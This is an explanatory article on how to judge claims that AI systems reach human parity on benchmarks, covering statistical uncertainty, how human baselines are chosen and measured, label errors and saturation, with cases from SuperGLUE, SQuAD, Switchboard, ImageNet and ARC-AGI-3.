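# How to judge whether an AI system has reached human parity on a benchmark

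## What does it mean to say that an AI system has reached human parity on a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, faulty programs to repair or games to play. The scoring rule turns a system's performance into a score, often the percentage of tasks it got right. Many benchmarks also have a human baseline, which is a score measured, borrowed or assumed for people on the same tasks. An AI system has reached human parity when its score equals or exceeds a named human baseline on a named benchmark.

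Claims of human parity serve as milestones in AI research. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) observes that machine-learning researchers conventionally consider a problem solved when the best system, working alone, surpasses a human baseline. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026*, lists several long-running benchmarks on which leading systems now meet or exceed human performance, including ImageNet (labelling photographs) and SuperGLUE (understanding English text). More recently, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a new model, included a statement by Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation that the model was "effectively reaching human parity" on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the foundation runs.

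The AI system compared with humans may be an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models, or of several attempts by one model, into one answer. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. If three of five models pick B on a multiple-choice question, the ensemble's answer is B.

### Two rules for comparing the scores

Suppose that people score 80 on a benchmark of 100 questions, and that three AI systems score 79, 80 and 83. The quickest way to judge the systems is to compare only the reported scores. Under this point-score rule, a system reaches parity when its reported score is at or above the reported human baseline. The system with 79 is below the baseline, the one with 80 matches it and the one with 83 surpasses it.

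Stanford HAI's main chart of progress shows each year's best model as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means a result 5% better than the human one. The three invented systems would appear at about 99%, 100% and 104%.

The point-score rule is easy to apply because nobody has to choose a confidence level. It is also hard to dispute, because a developer whose system falls one question short cannot cite uncertainty to claim parity. Its weakness is that the result depends partly on luck. A system that scored 80 might well have scored 76 or 84 if the benchmark's creators had written a different 100 questions of the same kind.

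The statistical rule guards against this by accounting for the uncertainty in each number. A system is above or below the baseline only if their scores differ by more than chance variation would explain. It matches the baseline only if we can rule out any difference larger than a margin fixed in advance. Often the evidence supports none of these three verdicts, and the result is undetermined, which cannot happen under the point-score rule.

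With only 100 questions, the results for all three invented systems are undetermined. A score near 80 has a standard error (the typical amount it would vary if the test were redrawn) of about four points, larger than any of the gaps between the systems' scores and the human score. Even the system that scored exactly 80 has not been shown to match humans, because its result is consistent with a true difference of several points in either direction. A larger test reduces the standard error. The table assumes 95% confidence and a human score as uncertain as the system's, and it counts a difference within one and a half points as a match.

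| System's score (people: 80%) | Point-score rule | Statistical rule, 100 questions | Statistical rule, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | below | undetermined | undetermined |
| 80% | matched | undetermined | matched |
| 83% | surpassed | undetermined | surpassed |

Even with 10,000 questions, we can't determine whether the system that scored 79% has reached parity, because its score is consistent with both a true gap of two points and no gap. A system that scored 60% would be below the baseline under either rule, on either test.

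How much chance matters depends on which questions the claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. For somebody who cares only about those 100 questions, a lead of 83 to 80 needs much less support. A claim that the system is better than people at questions of that sort must also allow for chance in which questions were included. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, NIST found that some pairs of language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

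Scores also vary when the questions stay the same. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework developed at Google DeepMind, notes that a model can give very different results when it repeats a task. The scores in OpenAI's announcement are the maximum at any effort setting, and the highest of several noisy results tends to be a little above what a new run would give. Under the point-score rule, that small difference can be enough for a system to count as having reached parity.

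The human baseline is also a measurement, with its own error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends reporting standard errors or confidence intervals, and adds that human baselines "should themselves be statistically robust". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. It found that 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline, but only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even if every benchmark in the smaller group also had a human baseline, about half of the human comparisons would have neither uncertainty estimates nor statistical tests. A reader who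 knows the number of questions can estimate only part of the missing uncertainty.

### The choices inside a parity claim

Both rules start from two numbers, and those numbers depend on choices that headlines rarely include: which baseline, which people, which version of the test, which metric, and one system or several. ARC-AGI-3 is a good example because its makers have written openly about most of these choices. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based environments, much like small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a sequence of actions.

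When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, its human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players in each environment, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize later switched to the median player on each level so that one unusually efficient run would no longer set the standard. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, this and a related scoring change had a net effect of about half a percentage point on both human and AI scores. The meaning of parity changed more than the scores did, because a system now has to keep up with a typical first-time player instead of the second-best of ten.

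GPT-6 Astra reached parity with the human median. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than this baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only players who completed the level, which probably makes it a somewhat harder standard than the median of everyone who tried.

Baselines can differ even more in who was tested than in which statistic is reported. ARC Prize did not select its participants for puzzle-solving experience or ability. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) note in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that systems tested on GPQA Diamond are usually compared with experts in the relevant science, who average about 70%. They argue that "human-level" claims depend on both the benchmark and the sample of people, and that samples are often whoever was easy to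 recruit. Burnell and colleagues would use a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and place each system along the distribution of human scores. A system above the median outperforms at least half of the sample and one at the 99th percentile outperforms almost everyone in it, but both could be described as human-level.

The version of a test is easy to overlook. OSWorld measures how well AI systems carry out tasks on a computer, and Stanford HAI put the best result at 66.3%, within 6 percentage points of human performance, which implies a human figure of about 72%. OpenAI's announcement reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a subset of OSWorld 2.0 tasks that work offline, with partial credit for unfinished work. That score can't show whether Astra has reached parity with the 72% human figure, because the two numbers come from different tests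 with different scoring.

The metric determines what the system has to be good at. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions that change the state of the game, and The Decoder notes that internal computation does not count, so a system may deliberate at length before each move without lowering its score. The score also leaves out cost. R&D World, a trade publication, reported that one of Astra's test runs cost $18,817 and another $26,098. A metric based on cost or time could give a quite different result for the same play. Action efficiency is still a reasonable measure because it captures how much a player has to try out before understanding a new game, but the 96.0% establishes parity only in actions.

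It can also be hard to say what counts as "the system". Astra achieved its result using a harness (the software around a model that manages its inputs and memory) that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including built-in tools and any other AI systems it may call, because that is what people will use and because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They concede that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

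Whether a system reaches parity can also depend on how many attempts it gets. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. If the human baseline were 95%, the same model would score below it with one attempt and above it with four, on the same tasks. The four-attempt score counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, whereas an ensemble using a majority vote has to settle on one answer.

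### Parity, ability and saturation

Benchmarks are usually named and publicized for an ability such as reasoning, coding or general intelligence. Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. A system reaches parity when it matches human performance on the task, as scored by the metric. Whether that parity extends to the phenomenon depends on construct validity, the degree to which the score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure. Just over half of the benchmark papers in their review (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity.

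The gap can have mundane causes. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that contestants sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so success on them would not predict success with larger numbers. Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025) illustrates the general point with a calculator, which is good at arithmetic but not smarter than people. AI performance has been similarly uneven. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 a Google system scored at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people.

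One remedy is to look at several benchmarks together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a capability as a construct, a quantity that can't be measured directly as height can. If several mathematics benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should at least partly agree, and parity on all of them would be better evidence than parity on one. Burnell and colleagues propose testing ten cognitive faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and treat a score below the human median on any one of them as a sign of significant weakness. According to R&D World, ARC Prize cautioned that saturating its own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, does not prove artificial general intelligence, since the environments are bounded and deterministic.

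How well an AI system performs on its own may also be a poor guide to how well it works with people. Kulveit and colleagues cite experiments in which maximizing a system's standalone accuracy made the human-AI team less effective, because people struggled to predict what the more complex model would do.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes the leading systems. This definition doesn't depend on human scores, so a benchmark can be saturated without systems having reached human parity, and vice versa. For example, if people score 40% on a test and the three best models score 45%, 60% and 75%, all three have passed the human baseline, but the test still separates them easily. Both conditions now roughly hold on GPQA Diamond, where the six models in OpenAI's comparison score between 92.6% and 96.0%, close to one another and far above the experts' 70%.

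Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure saturation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated when the gap between the best model and the median model is less than 5% of the possible score range. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap to get R, then defines a saturation index as exp(−R²). The index approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. It is 0.37 when the gap is one standard error and 0.94 when the gap is a quarter of a standard error.

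Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation. The exact count should be treated with some caution, because only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same category when they changed how strongly test size affects the calculation, although the ranking stayed much the same. The index also uses the best observed score in place of a true ceiling, so a benchmark can receive a high value when all the leading models do equally badly. They call this stagnation, and the models may still score far below the human baseline on such a benchmark.

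## How do benchmark creators measure human performance, and what goes wrong?

Researchers usually measure a human baseline in six steps. They recruit people, train them, choose test items, collect answers, combine those into one answer per item, and score the result. Each step can raise or lower the baseline, even if human ability stays the same. SuperGLUE, a test of English understanding released in 2019, is a useful example because its creators described their procedure in detail and another team later audited it.

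*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) combines eight existing language tasks with two smaller diagnostic sets. In BoolQ, one of the eight tasks, the test-taker reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a yes-or-no question that somebody had typed into Google. The team reused human scores from earlier papers for four of the tasks and measured human performance themselves on the other four and the diagnostic sets.

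### From recruitment to a score

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They earned an estimated $23.75 an hour on average, according to an outside website. Crowd workers were a reasonable choice because Wang and colleagues wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve, but other recruits might have scored differently. The procedure followed the one used for GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, by Nangia and Bowman (2019) in *Human vs. Muppet*. On GLUE's test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, their crowd workers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3.

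SuperGLUE's workers read a page of instructions and practised on up to 30 items, checking each answer against the official one. To go on to the real test, a worker had to complete at least five practice items and score at or above the median of everyone who practised. The baseline should therefore describe the better half of the recruits, but the screening may have been looser in practice. Nangia and Bowman could not fully stop their own workers from changing practice answers after seeing the correct ones, so they set a low passing score of 65% and didn't rely on it to select people.

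For most of the tasks they measured, the SuperGLUE team drew 100 items at random from the test. Five workers answered each item, and the team took the majority vote. Voting removes many individual mistakes, so the baseline measures how well a panel of five performs rather than a typical worker.

The last step was to compare the panel's answers with the official ones, and on BoolQ they agreed 89.0% of the time. With 100 items, that score has a standard error of about three points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 83% to 95%. On COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, the panel got everything right. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the true error rate, because a panel that gets 3% of items wrong on average would still get 100 random items right about one time in twenty.

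Wang and colleagues also used human scores to decide which tasks to include. They dropped several on which BERT, a leading language model of the time, beat or nearly matched people. On PAWS-Wiki, a paraphrase task, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. Dropping these tasks made sense for a benchmark meant to leave room for progress, but it also created part of the human lead at launch. They were also more likely to keep a task if its measured human score was high by chance, which probably raised the final baselines slightly.

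### Different items, different pay

By 2023, AI systems had passed the human scores on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks and diagnostic sets. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how researchers had produced those scores. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) In their view, the most glaring problem was that people and systems had often answered different sets of items. The table gives their counts for the eight main tasks.

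| Task | Items people answered | Items systems answered | Share | People behind the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 3,245 | 3% | five crowd workers per item, majority vote |
| RTE | 500 | 3,000 | 17% | five crowd workers per item, majority vote |
| COPA | 100 | 500 | 20% | five crowd workers per item, majority vote |
| WiC | 300 | 1,400 | 21% | four annotators, scores averaged |
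| CB | 100 | 250 | 40% | five crowd workers per item, majority vote |
| MultiRC | 166 | 166 | 100% | four native speakers, majority vote |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 2,257 crowd workers |
| WSC | 146 | 146 | 100% | five crowd workers per item, majority vote |

Two of these rows conflict with the SuperGLUE paper. It lists only 300 test items for RTE, which is probably a misprint because people answered 500. It also notes that MultiRC's human score came from one instalment of a test released in stages, so the score covered only part of the test.

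The low percentages are less of a problem than they appear, because a random sample is as likely to be too easy as too hard. Sampling does add chance error, but the size of that error depends mainly on how many items people answered, not on their share of the test. A hundred items from a test of 3,245 give almost the same standard error as a hundred from a test of 300,000. A hundred is still a small sample, though. On BoolQ, where people answered that many, the best system in the audit's comparison scored 92.4, little more than one standard error above the human score. Reporting each system's score on the items that people answered would remove some of this uncertainty, since neither side would then have easier questions.

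Some of SuperGLUE's human baselines measure a typical annotator, and others measure a panel. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, four annotators each scored between 79% and 82%, and the 80% baseline is their average. A system that scores above 80% has therefore beaten a typical annotator. The baseline on BoolQ is 89%, and a system that scores above it has beaten a panel. SuperGLUE's overall human score of 89.8 averages both kinds of baseline.

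Pay also varied, from $17 an hour for RTE's workers on the main task to, according to Tedeschi and colleagues, $3.60 for ReCoRD's. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that low pay may partly explain the large gap on ReCoRD, where people scored 91.7 and the best listed system scored 96.4. This is plausible because badly paid workers have a reason to hurry, but they did not test it by giving the same items to better-paid workers.

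They make a similar suggestion about MultiRC, where the pay is unknown. In MultiRC, the test-taker reads a paragraph and a question, then marks each of several candidate answers as true or false. People scored 81.8 and the best listed system 89.6, one of the widest gaps on the benchmark. The audit treats the human figure as an error rate of 18.2%, but 81.8 is an F1 score, which combines the share of answers marked true that were correct with the share of true answers that were marked. Suppose 11 of 25 candidate answers are true, and somebody marks 11 as true and gets nine of them right. The F1 score is 81.8, but only four of the 25 judgements are wrong, an error rate of 16%. If there were more false candidates and the person correctly rejected them, the error rate would be lower and F1 would not change. The human result on MultiRC is still surprisingly weak, but we can't tell from F1 alone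 how often people were wrong.

### Scoring one worker against the others

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, raised a different scoring problem because its questions have no fixed options. The test-taker reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and highlights the words that answer a question. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected at least three answers to each test question from different crowd workers. They treated the second answer as the human attempt and the others as the answer key. People scored 77.0% for exact match and 86.8% for F1, which here measures how much the words in two answers overlap.

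Most of the mismatches came from workers highlighting different amounts of the same phrase. One worker might choose "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Both have understood the paragraph, but the exact-match score is zero. The F1 score is 67%, because the shorter answer contains no wrong words but includes only half the words in the longer one.

SQuAD 1.1, the version that most researchers went on to use, kept the practice of scoring a single worker, which understates what people can do. Every mistake the worker makes counts, because there are no other workers to outvote it. The answer key consists of other workers' answers, so a good answer can fail because somebody else highlighted more words or made a mistake. The worker also has fewer chances to match the key, because their own answer is removed from it, while a system can match any of the collected answers.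 The recommended pace was five questions in two minutes, at $9 an hour. The resulting score may be a fair estimate of how well one hurried worker agrees with another, but not of how well people can read.

The choice of the second answer was arbitrary. *FQuAD* (2020), a similar French dataset, avoided it by treating each of three answers in turn as the human attempt and averaging the results. This uses more of the data, but each attempt is still compared with only two reference answers. *NewsQA* (2016) measured human F1 on SQuAD by another method and got 80.7%, where SQuAD's creators had reported 90.5% on their development set. The best published model at the time scored 77.8%, so the human lead was almost 13 points on one measurement and about three on the other.

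For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, replaced the earlier single-worker method, which they noted had probably underestimated human performance. They collected an average of 4.8 human answers per question and took a majority vote, breaking ties in favour of giving an answer and then of shorter answers. They allowed workers a minute per question and paid them $10.50 an hour.

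Human exact match rose from 82.3% on SQuAD 1.1 to 86.9% on SQuAD 2.0, but the whole rise can't be credited to voting because the questions changed too. About half of the questions in the new test have no answer in the paragraph, and the correct response is to mark them as unanswerable, so people can't lose an exact match on them by highlighting an extra word. Human F1, which already gave partial credit for phrases that were too long or too short, fell from 91.2% to 89.5%.

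### When the official answer is wrong

All of these methods depend on a correct answer key. A label error is a benchmark item whose official answer is wrong or ambiguous. Tedeschi and colleagues found a clear one in BoolQ, where a question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is yes, but the passage says that shower gels contain milder cleaning agents than shampoos and are an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute.

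A careful reader of the passage will answer no and lose the point. A majority vote doesn't help, because five careful readers would all answer no. If this item were in a sample of 100, it would lower the human baseline by one percentage point.

A trained system can get the point another way. Systems on the leaderboard could learn from all 9,427 of BoolQ's training questions. If most training questions beginning with "is it bad to" had the official answer yes, a system could learn that association and answer yes here, whatever the passage contains. The human workers saw at most 30 practice items, too few to notice such a pattern, and would have had little reason to follow it against the plain meaning of the text.

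Label errors can change how people and systems rank, as well as lowering everyone's score. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 50 of the official answers are wrong. A person and a system each give the true answer to 96% of the other 950, earning 912 points. On the 50 faulty questions, the person earns a point only by making a mistake, which happens about twice, for a total score of 91.4%. If the wrong official answers follow no pattern, the system does no better. But if it has learned to reproduce half of them, it earns 25 points on those questions instead of two and scores 93.7%. Under the point-score rule, it has surpassed the person, although it reads no better.

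There is good evidence that trained systems learn quirks of this general kind. Tedeschi and colleagues cite experiments on entailment tasks, where the test-taker decides whether one statement follows from another. Some models that never saw the first statement still did better than they would have by always giving the most common answer. They relied on single words, often negations, that crowd workers tended to use when writing conclusions that did not follow.

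Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the official labels for Quora Question Pairs, a GLUE task about whether two questions are paraphrases. People who had seen 20 examples scored 80.4%, while BERT, trained on 364,000, scored 89.3%. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 1,000 examples, its score fell to 77.8%, below the human score. Much of the model's lead seems to have come from learning what the labels meant in that dataset.

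They also rescored people and systems on only the items where all five workers agreed, which should leave out most of the unclear ones. Averaged across GLUE, people's lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. This fits the idea that unclear items lower people's scores, but items on which people agree also tend to be items they find easy, so the gap would probably have widened anyway. They add that systems scored lower on some of these unanimous subsets than on the full tests, and interpret this as a sign that the systems had learned the datasets' quirks. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because BERT's accuracy fell on only one task, WNLI, where no system was then doing better than always giving the most common answer. Its only other drop was on one of the two metrics for a sentence-similarity task.

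The audit doesn't show how common label errors are, because the auditors looked for problem items in tasks with suspiciously low human scores instead of drawing a random sample. SuperGLUE's test labels are private, so their examples presumably come from the public training and development items. Other researchers have counted more systematically. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators marked 13% of the questions in BoolQ-X, a dataset derived from BoolQ, as unanswerable, although each had an official yes or no answer. One was whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, and its passage never mentions Australia. SQuAD's creators inspected 192 items and judged 6.1% ambiguous. For SQuAD 2.0, they inspected 100 supposedly unanswerable questions and found that seven had answers. If the test set is similar, a person who answers correctly will be marked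 wrong on more than 3% of all its questions.

Those rates are large compared with the score gaps that decide parity claims. If 13% of BoolQ's test questions were unanswerable and people guessed right on half of them, the wrong guesses alone would have lowered their score by about 6.5 points, more than half of the 11 points they lost.

Some supposed errors are debatable. Tedeschi and colleagues object to a BoolQ item's official answer, that a redback spider's bite can kill, because they see no evidence for it in the passage. But the passage says that nobody has died directly from a bite since an antivenom became available in 1956, which suggests that people had died before. They also object to CB items that label a claim false when the speaker doesn't believe it. They point out that not believing a claim doesn't make it false, but SuperGLUE's workers had instructions to judge what the speaker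 believed, which makes the label reasonable.

Ambiguous questions can also lead most people to give an answer that is scored as wrong. At a conference in Copenhagen, Tedeschi and colleagues asked 25 participants whether "line" means the same thing in a sentence about a dead phone line and in the phrase "a dedicated line". WiC's official answer is yes, but 14 of the 25 answered no.

### Whether people are really better

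Tedeschi and colleagues argue that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman, but that without results from fairer experiments, nobody could claim that people were still ahead either.

Their caution is justified, partly because the flaws bias the human score in both directions. Faulty labels, hurried work and short training lower it, while majority voting and screening out workers who do badly during practice raise it. The human score on CB is also raised because the benchmark contains only items on which the original annotators mostly agreed. The audit focuses on flaws that lower the human score and does not estimate the size of most of them, so even the direction of the total error is uncertain.

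Later reviews suggest that these problems extend beyond SuperGLUE and SQuAD. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) applied a checklist to 115 human baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

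Better documentation would let readers see which way a weak baseline might be biased, though it wouldn't fix the baseline. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, developers state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. They also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between the human test and the AI system's. If they summarize the human results with something other than the mean or the measure they used for the model, they explain why. Tedeschi and colleagues would go further and publish every individual answer, so that anyone could recalculate the baseline with a different method.

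### A baseline from two people per task

Measuring human performance is harder when one task takes hours. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can build AI agents for businesses. The builder questions a simulated business user, explores the company's data and tools, and delivers an agent, which must then handle cases the builder has never seen. The seven tasks include checking supplier invoices and helping bank customers.

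Two people attempted each task independently, and none of the participants had written the tasks. They had a soft limit of four hours and could question the same simulated user as the AI builder and use Claude Code, a programming assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.8. Srivastava and colleagues scored each person's agent separately, since two finished agents can't be combined by a vote as two answers can. They compared these scores with the average for three successful builds by Opus 4.8 working alone in the researchers' own software.

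| Task | Two human attempts | Human average | Opus 4.8 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checking | 99%, 99% | 99% | 72% |
| Customer-call records | 45%, 74% | 60% | 64% |
| Compliance review | 43%, 66% | 54% | 35% |
| Slide decks | 43%, 64% | 54% | 70% |
| Airline service | 56%, 68% | 62% | 61% |
| Customer-database questions | 51%, 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Banking service | 9%, 21% | 15% | 9% |

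Whether the model reached parity depends heavily on how we use the two human attempts. Under the point-score rule, the model reaches the human average on three of the seven tasks. It reaches the better human score on one task, slide decks, and the weaker score on five. On every task except invoice checking, the gap between the two people's scores was larger than the gap between their average and the model's score. A third participant could easily have changed the result on several tasks, so we can't conclude from these figures that either side is better overall.

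People working with Opus 4.8 were measured against Opus 4.8 working alone, so the baseline can't show how the model compares with unaided people. It comes closer to showing what a person adds to the model, but the software also differed. The participants could use Claude Code, while the scores in the table came from a different setup. On the benchmark's main metric, Opus 4.8 working alone averaged 43.2% in Claude Code and 34.9% in the setup used for the table, so some of the apparent human contribution may come from Claude Code.

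The main metric is also unsuitable for comparison with the human scores. The best result, 59.1% for the newer Claude Opus 5, looks almost equal to the human average of about 58% across the seven tasks, but the two are calculated differently. The human figure is an ordinary average, while the 59.1% counts only the lowest score that three separately built agents achieved on each test case. If two agents handle a case perfectly and the third fails, the case scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 67%.

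The baseline is more informative about the tasks. Both people scored 99% on invoice checking, so the task is solvable within the rules and the model's 72% reflects a real shortfall, although its three builds varied widely. Banking service was hard for everyone, including people with an AI assistant. People drew out 83% of the requirements that the simulated user would reveal only when asked, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for Opus 5, which may help explain where the models do worse than people.

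## Which figure should be used when baselines disagree or none was measured?

Some benchmarks have several human baselines, and others have no measured one. In both cases, anyone who claims parity has to choose a figure. That choice can decide whether the claim holds, so it helps to know where each figure came from.

Often the benchmark's creators measure people themselves, as SuperGLUE's did for some of its tasks. They usually do this before they know which systems will compete, so they have little opportunity to favour one. In other cases, researchers measure people only after systems have started competing, as Nangia and Bowman did for GLUE. These researchers can avoid known mistakes, but they already know what score a system has to beat.

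A developer may also measure people to judge its own system. It has the most to gain from a low human score, but it may be the only party willing to pay for the work. Finally, someone may assume a figure without testing anyone, usually because the tasks look easy for people.

### Speech recognition: 4%, 5.9% and 5.1%

Switchboard is a collection of recorded phone calls between strangers who discuss a set topic. A test that NIST ran in 2000 combines some of these calls with more casual ones between friends and relatives, from a collection called CallHome. Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of words that are wrong, missing or added, divided by the number of words in the official transcript.

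For years, researchers took the human error rate on Switchboard to be about 4%. For example, *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) used this figure. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong et al., 2016) traced the figure to a paper that attributed it to a "personal communication" and gave no data.

Xiong and colleagues worked at Microsoft, so they were measuring a target for their own system. The company paid a commercial vendor to transcribe recordings every week. One person transcribed the speech, and a second listened and corrected the text. One week, the team added the test calls to the vendor's work without comment. The vendor's error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome.

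Microsoft announced in 2016 that its system had also reached 5.9% on Switchboard, and its chief speech scientist, Xuedong Huang, said, "We've reached human parity." A revised version of the paper reported 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, slightly better than the people on both. The lead on Switchboard was about 20 words out of 21,400. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017), by two members of the team, found no statistically significant difference between the system and the people.

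Microsoft's procedure guarded fairly well against the risk that a developer makes its own baseline too easy to beat. The transcribers did not know about the experiment. The team also removed formatting differences from the human transcripts by trial and error, which Stolcke and Droppo admit was effectively cheating in the transcribers' favour. The more serious limitation was that the team measured routine work, and more careful transcribers might do better.

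IBM soon tested three transcribers with good records on past projects (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*). A fourth, senior transcriber checked their work, and the table gives their error rates after checking.

| Transcriber or system | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's transcriber 1 | 5.6% | 7.8% |
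| IBM's transcriber 2 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3 | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| Microsoft's 2016 system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's 2017 system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM used the scores of the second transcriber, the best of three, as the human baseline and concluded that its system had not reached parity. Choosing the best person by their scores on the test itself makes the baseline slightly too demanding, because that person was probably somewhat lucky. But the three transcribers' average error rate on Switchboard is 5.3%, and Microsoft's 5.8% is worse than that too.

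On CallHome, it hardly matters which of IBM's transcribers we use. Even the least accurate had an error rate of 8.7% before checking, well below either system's. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that IBM's transcribers did so much better than Microsoft's partly because they could listen to the whole conversation, while Microsoft's heard the same isolated snippets that the system was given.

Microsoft accepted the harder target, and Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*. Microsoft announced this as a new milestone, but the paper left CallHome for future work, so the result supported only the Switchboard half of the company's original claim. A later version of the 2016 paper has the more cautious title *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* and concludes that such systems are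 "approximating human parity".

It isn't obvious that 5.1% should have replaced 5.9%, because the two studies measured different things. Microsoft's figure is a good estimate of the error rate a customer gets from an ordinary professional service. IBM's is closer to the best people can do, and Stolcke and Droppo estimate that it took 12 to 18 rounds of listening. They point out that more transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would make even fewer errors, and they ask how much of this effort should count toward the human baseline. They also cite an earlier study of similar calls, in which very careful transcribers disagreed with one another on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%.

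Both baselines also depended on an official transcript that contained mistakes. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a linguist correct it and changed some scoring rules, including one that always counted "I'm" as two words. The error rate of a newer IBM system fell from 4.3% to 2.3%, while the two most accurate of four human transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8% under the new rules.

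The system was therefore well ahead of ordinary professional transcription. The linguist could consult the human transcripts but not those of any system, which may have slightly favored the human transcribers. The system also had advantages, since it received recordings already cut into utterances and had trained on other calls by most of the test speakers. Comparing its 2.3% with IBM's human figure of 5.1% would exaggerate its lead, because the 5.1% comes from the uncorrected transcript.

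### ImageNet: a baseline from one person

In ImageNet's yearly competition, systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. The top-5 error rate is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the official label. The usual human baseline, 5.1%, comes from one person.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), in which the competition's organizers reported human performance, gives results for two annotators. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with an error rate of 5.1%. The second practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 test images with an error rate of 12.0%. GoogLeNet, the winning system of 2014, had error rates of 6.8% on the first annotator's images and 5.8% on the second's, so it did worse than the first annotator and much better than the second.

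The organizers had good reason to rely mainly on the first annotator. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from not noticing that the correct category was on the list, a mistake that practice makes less common. But one well-practised person's score can't show how much trained people vary. The choice of images also adds chance error. With 1,500 images, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so the first annotator's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2%.

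The first claims of superhuman accuracy used this figure. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) compared its system with the 5.1% and called the result the first published case of surpassing people on the task. It added that this did not make machines better than people at recognizing objects in general.

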